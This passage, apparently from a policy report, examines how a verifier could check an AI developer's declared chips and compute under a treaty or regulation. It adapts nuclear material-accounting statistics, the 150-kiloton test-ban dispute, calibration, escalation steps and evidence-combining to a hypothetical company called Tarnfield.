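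The argument assumes a treaty under which someone tracks every new chip from the factory. No such system exists, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and political obstacles out of their analysis. Epoch AI's low estimate for all chips smuggled past today's export controls by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill 29 sites of 10,000 each. Control over new chips is therefore already failing at a scale where satellite detection still works. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards. If developers learned to train dangerous models on those, tracking would become much harder too, because so many are in private hands.

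A cheat who needs many small sites also runs a higher risk of being caught. If each of 20 sites has a 5% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that the verifier finds at least one is 64%, and documents at that site may lead to the others. This protection disappears as the compute needed for a violation falls, because the cheat then needs only one small site. Suppose training a model now takes 800 H100s running for a year, and the compute needed halves every year. After three years, 100 H100s would be enough, and they fit into a single container. The argument seems right on this point, and better satellites would only delay the problem.

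The best response is probably to start tracking new chips early, which Scher and Thiergart also consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, a registry that recorded every chip sold from today would cover about 60% of all the AI computing power sold up to that point after one year, and about 84% after two, even if it included no older chips. At that rate, each year of delay would multiply the untracked stock by about 2.5.

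## Deciding what a discrepancy means

The checks on chips, compute and data will turn up differences between Tarnfield's figures and the verifier's. Some will come from lies, but most from clerical errors, measurement errors and disputed definitions. Nuclear inspectors have been telling the two apart for half a century, and an AI verifier can borrow much of their method.

### Material unaccounted for

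Inspectors call the gap in a plant's accounts "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it for one area of a plant over one period:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 1,010 kg and has 184 kg left at the end. Then 6 kg is missing. That is normal, because weighing and chemical analysis are never exact and some plutonium sticks inside pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. If the standard error is 2 kg for each of the two stocks and 4 kg each for receipts and shipments, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the whole balance is:

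√(2² + 4² + 4² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 kg

The missing 6 kg is less than one standard error. A plant with an honest operator could easily have the same shortfall, and next year it might have a gain.

Inspectors typically treat a gap as significant when it exceeds two or three standard errors, which here means 12.6 or 19 kg. The choice depends on how many false alarms they will accept. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives a false-alarm rate of 1% as an example, while an older edition says 5% or less. A thief could take 8 kg of plutonium, the amount that counts as a significant quantity, without exceeding any of these limits. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF".

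Some systematic errors cancel. If the same scale weighs opening and closing stocks of about 200 kg and always reads 1% high, it adds about 2 kg to each, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, accounts for this in its formula for the standard error.

### Balances for chips and chip-hours

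Accelerators are more like sealed fuel assemblies than powder or liquid, because inspectors can count them one by one. For nuclear items of this kind, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and wants any other result investigated. The same standard applies to the stock balance of serial numbers described earlier.

A balance of chip-hours is less exact. In a 30-day month, 76,000 chips have 54.7 million hours available. Suppose Tarnfield declares 46 million hours of training and customers' work, 5.5 million idle and 2.5 million under repair. The remaining 0.7 million hours are unaccounted for, equal to about 970 chips running all month. Tarnfield could hide such a gap by overstating its idle time or its customers' use, just as a plutonium thief can cover a loss by overstating what the plant shipped or threw away.

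The analogy with plutonium accounting fails when the verifier converts chip-hours into FLOP. Plutonium that enters a plant must either still be there or have left, but a chip-hour can yield any amount of computation from zero to the chip's peak. Because utilisation varies so widely, the reporter can hide a large secret job by giving a false utilisation figure, while still accounting for every chip-hour.

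Compute also leaves no physical stock to remeasure. If inspectors doubt a plutonium balance, they can measure the stock again, and stolen plutonium will still be missing. Nobody can measure in June what the chips did in March, so the verifier has to close each month's balance with readings and committed logs from that month. And because there is no opening or closing stock of FLOP, a shared measurement error cannot cancel between the two.

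### Small differences over a year

Suppose Tarnfield understates its computation by 2% every month, and the verifier's monthly estimate has a random error of 3%. The monthly gap is 0.67 standard errors, which could easily be random error. A monthly test that wrongly flags 5% of honest reporters would catch the understatement only 16% of the time. Tarnfield's 76,000 chips equal 100,000 H100s, so at 40% utilisation the unreported 2% is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, two and a half times the EU threshold.

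Over twelve months the gaps add up to 24% of a month's work. The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of months:

24% / (3% × √12) ≈ 2.3 standard errors

At the same false-alarm rate, the verifier now catches Tarnfield about 75% of the time.

Testing every month separately works much worse. If each monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest reporter has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. If the verifier tightens the tests to bring that yearly chance down to 5%, its chance of catching Tarnfield in any of the twelve months is only 26%.

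No way of combining interim balances detects a slow loss of unknown pattern over a fixed period better than a single balance for the whole period. Sandia National Laboratories credits this general result to Avenhaus and Jaech. It also holds when balances are divided by location instead of time, as in the earlier example of the 25 racks. Smaller balances help locate a loss and can catch a sudden one sooner.

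### Cumulative-sum tests

With a yearly total, the verifier has to wait for the result and is less likely to catch a reporter that starts cheating late. Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF* notes that a running total detects slow losses best when they begin early. Months of honest readings that happened to come out low can offset a later loss.

Page's test, a kind of cumulative-sum test, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* gives the rule. Each month the verifier takes last month's score, adds the new difference, measured in standard errors, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and replaces any negative result with zero. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold h. A common choice for k is half the monthly loss the verifier wants to detect.

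Suppose Tarnfield reports honestly until June and then understates its compute by 4% a month, or 1.33 standard errors, so k is 0.67. With h at 3, an honest reporter would set off an alarm in fewer than one year in twenty. The differences in the table are invented.

| Month | Difference, in standard errors | Running total | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | −2.2 in all, none above 0.3 | −2.2 | 0 |
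| July | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| August | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| September | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| October | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| November | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| December | 0.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Page's test raises the alarm in November. The running total never does, because a year's total would have to reach 5.7 to be significant at the 5% level. A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for sudden ones, so a verifier may run the test with both on the same figures, setting each threshold high enough to keep the combined false-alarm rate acceptable.

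In nuclear accounting, a measurement error in one month carries over into the next, which mostly doesn't happen with compute. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so a single bad weighing makes one month appear to show a loss and the next a surplus. Nuclear accountants therefore usually transform the series to remove the links between months before applying Page's test. Sandia National Laboratories report that this combination works well when nobody knows the pattern of loss.

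Systematic error also limits these tests. Suppose the verifier's utilisation model has an unknown error that is the same every month, with a standard deviation of 2%, on top of the 3% random error. If the verifier allows for both errors, its chance of catching Tarnfield's 2% understatement over a year falls from 75% to 23%. Even with unlimited months of data, the chance would be only 26%.

A verifier that ignores the fixed error will wrongly flag more honest reporters. If its model's estimates are 2% too high, it will flag an honest Tarnfield 75% of the time, the same rate at which it would catch a cheat if its model were perfect. Collecting more data would make the verifier more confident in the false accusation.

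### The 150-kiloton dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over an error of this kind. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an allowance. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Instructions to the American ambassador in Moscow, published by the US State Department, show that the US government wanted to confirm this understanding with the Soviets and then tell the Senate about it.

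The allowance covered the tester's error in predicting its own explosion but not the other side's error in measuring it, which turned out to matter more. The United States estimated Soviet yields from distant seismic stations, and several estimates were well above 150 kilotons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

Many seismologists thought the estimates were biased. American formulas relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that lets more of the signal through. Seismologists put the difference at roughly 0.35 units of magnitude, enough to make an uncorrected estimate two to three times the explosion's real size. Even with an unbiased formula, about half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have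 appeared to exceed it.

American officials corrected their formulas for estimating Soviet test yields, but critics distrusted the corrections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complains that the Soviets nearly doubled their yields within a year of one such revision and again appeared to break the limit. The complaint is partisan, but the worry is reasonable, because a verifier that changes its formula after an awkward result may be fixing a mistake or avoiding a quarrel, and outsiders cannot tell which. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

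As a remedy, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of some past tests, so that both could calibrate their formulas. But that exchange had to wait for ratification, and the Reagan administration would not ratify until verification improved. The deadlock eased in 1988, when each country measured one of the other's explosions at close range. Technicians ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

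A new protocol in 1990 allowed such direct measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons, along with on-site inspections and seismic monitoring. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test in October.

An AI verifier should calibrate with the reporter before accusing anyone, preferably before the first report is due. The two sides could run a job of known size in one of Tarnfield's halls while both measure time and power, then repeat it for each type of chip and after major software changes. The verifier should supply the code and pick the chips. If Tarnfield controlled the job, it could make the chips waste electricity during the calibration, and the verifier would later underestimate the computation behind a given meter reading. Nuclear inspectors take a similar precaution by giving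 an operator reference samples to measure.

The rules should also set separate allowances for error in the reporter's figure and for uncertainty in the verifier's own measurement. The Commission's 30% margin covers the provider's estimate but not the AI Office's.

### From a query to a finding

Suppose that after calibration Tarnfield's reported compute for the year is still 2.3 standard errors too low. That is enough evidence to question Tarnfield but hardly enough to fine it, because a verifier that tests 40 honest reporters a year at a 5% false-alarm rate will flag two of them on average.

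| Step | What the verifier does | What can end the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks in confidence for an explanation and records | Records made before the query explain the gap |
| Corrected report | Lets the reporter correct its figures | A documented mistake accounts for the whole gap |
| Wider sample | Draws new chips, logs or segments and tries a second method | The new results fall within the tolerance |
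| Challenge inspection | Visits a particular place at short notice | Inspectors find only what the reporter declared |
| Finding | Sends the evidence to an independent panel | The panel decides and gives reasons |

The query should identify the month and the figure without revealing the verifier's own estimate. If Tarnfield learns that the verifier measured 4% more, it can invent a 4% error to explain the gap. Baker and colleagues propose a treaty scheme with escalating responses to ambiguous findings, and they point out that arms control treaties often set up a permanent commission where experts settle such questions quietly. The AI Office's informal dialogues could do the same for companies.

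A corrected report should name the entry it changes, as IAEA rules require. Honest reporters need to be able to correct mistakes without penalty, or they will hide them. But the verifier should keep a list of corrections. If Tarnfield has corrected nine figures in three years, all upwards and all after the verifier queried them, that pattern is evidence of concealment.

The wider sample has to use new evidence, because testing the same twelve months again with a different formula mostly repeats the same errors. If two independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest reporter has a one in 400 chance of failing both. When the chip count is in doubt, the verifier can inspect several sites on the same day. The IAEA does this to stop operators from moving nuclear material between plants to have it counted twice.

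A challenge inspection gives the verifier access to places and records beyond those it may routinely see. The IAEA can request a "special inspection" when a state's explanations and the results of routine visits are not enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. States tend not to use a power that everyone considers an accusation. An AI treaty could make these inspections less dramatic by giving each party a small yearly quota and expecting the parties to use it.

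Baker and colleagues add two harsher options. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the reporter switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost Tarnfield about $3.6 million a day, so it makes sense only when the suspected run is dangerous and still going. The other option is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability, to deter a reporter from committing many ambiguous violations. States might accept such penalties in a treaty, but a court is unlikely to let a regulator fine a company for probably breaking the law. Tests that add up the small gaps deal with the same problem more fairly.

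### Refusals and missing logs

An adverse inference treats a refusal or a missing record as evidence that the information would have hurt the reporter. Verification could hardly work without some form of this inference, because a cheating reporter could otherwise claim to have lost every damaging log. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, or make non-cooperation itself a violation.

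North Korea's case shows why the second is safer. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that might hold waste from the separation, and North Korea refused. The agency's board then found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and told the UN Security Council that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had gone missing. The board could fully support that statement without knowing how much plutonium there was.

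How strongly missing logs suggest cheating depends on how often honest reporters lose theirs. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that Tarnfield is cheating, and the logs for a sampled week are missing. If 2% of honest reporters would have lost them and 40% of cheating reporters would claim to have lost them, the chance that Tarnfield is cheating rises to 51%. If 20% of honest reporters would have lost them, it rises only to about 10%. The verifier can estimate how often honest reporters lose logs from all the reporters it samples, and a clear legal duty to keep backups would make such losses less common.

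When a party loses electronic records, American federal courts may presume that the content was unfavourable to that party only if it meant to keep the records from the other side, though they can order milder remedies when the loss does harm. By the same logic, the verifier could count the hours covered by Tarnfield's missing log as unexplained, and therefore against Tarnfield, but it should need more evidence before it alleges fraud. A refusal, unlike a missing log, is always a choice, but the reporter may have a lawful reason, such as protecting a customer's medical data, and should be able to offer another way to check the same fact.

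### Combining independent evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the reporter is cheating divided by the probability of seeing it if the reporter is honest. The yearly compute test flags 75% of reporters that cheat in the way Tarnfield might and 5% of honest ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 15. If the chance of cheating was 5% before the test, or odds of 1 to 19, an alarm raises the odds to 15 to 19, a chance of 44%.

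Now suppose a power meter also shows an anomaly, which 40% of cheats and 10% of honest operators would produce, a ratio of 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the verifier can multiply their ratios, and the chance of cheating rises to 76%.

The two alarms may not be independent. If both methods rely on the same wrong figure for an H100's power draw, a single mistake caused both alarms, and the true chance is still about 44%. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification and call them "largely independent", because a flaw in a chip's security features should not affect what an engineer says in an interview. Evidence within one layer is less likely to be independent. Two tips may come from the same employee, and two intelligence reports from the same newspaper article. Before multiplying, the verifier should look for a single mistake that could have produced all of its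 evidence.

The verifier should also include clean results in the calculation, because if it counts only alarms, it will find enough of them to suspect any developer it watches for long enough. Suppose it re-runs parts of the declared training, using a test that 95% of honest developers and 20% of developers cheating in this way would pass. If Tarnfield passes, the ratio is 0.21, which lowers the chance that it is cheating from 76% to 40%.

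The starting figure of 5% is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody knows how often AI developers lie to regulators. One state may start from 50% for a rival and 1% for an ally. A panel can avoid some of this disagreement by publishing the ratios and letting each party apply its own starting figure.

### Protecting honest reporters and their secrets

Even a false alarm that ends with a query can hurt Tarnfield, because if news of it leaks, customers may leave before the company can answer. The early steps should therefore stay confidential, and each should have a deadline so that a company does not remain under suspicion for years. The team that raised the alarm should not decide the case. If the evidence clears Tarnfield, the verifier should say so in writing. It should also pay the extra costs of the investigation, unless Tarnfield's careless records caused them.

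Before an AI panel makes any finding, the reporter must be able to see the evidence, including the calibration data and the alarm threshold, and have its own expert repeat the calculation. This is harder when the evidence came from a spy or an employee who fears retaliation. Some courts let a security-cleared advocate examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. An AI panel could do the same, but it should not find a breach on secret evidence alone.

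An investigation should also protect the reporter's trade secrets. As it becomes more intrusive, Baker and colleagues propose first having the tests reveal more detail, then letting more people see the reporter's declarations, starting with the reporter's own relevant employees, and having the verifier's staff read the code only as a last resort. Inspectors on a challenge visit can agree to look only at serial numbers, cables and power meters while Tarnfield covers its screens. Anyone who sees more should be barred from working for a competitor for a year or two, because a developer that expects an inspection to leak its methods has a legitimate reason to refuse it.
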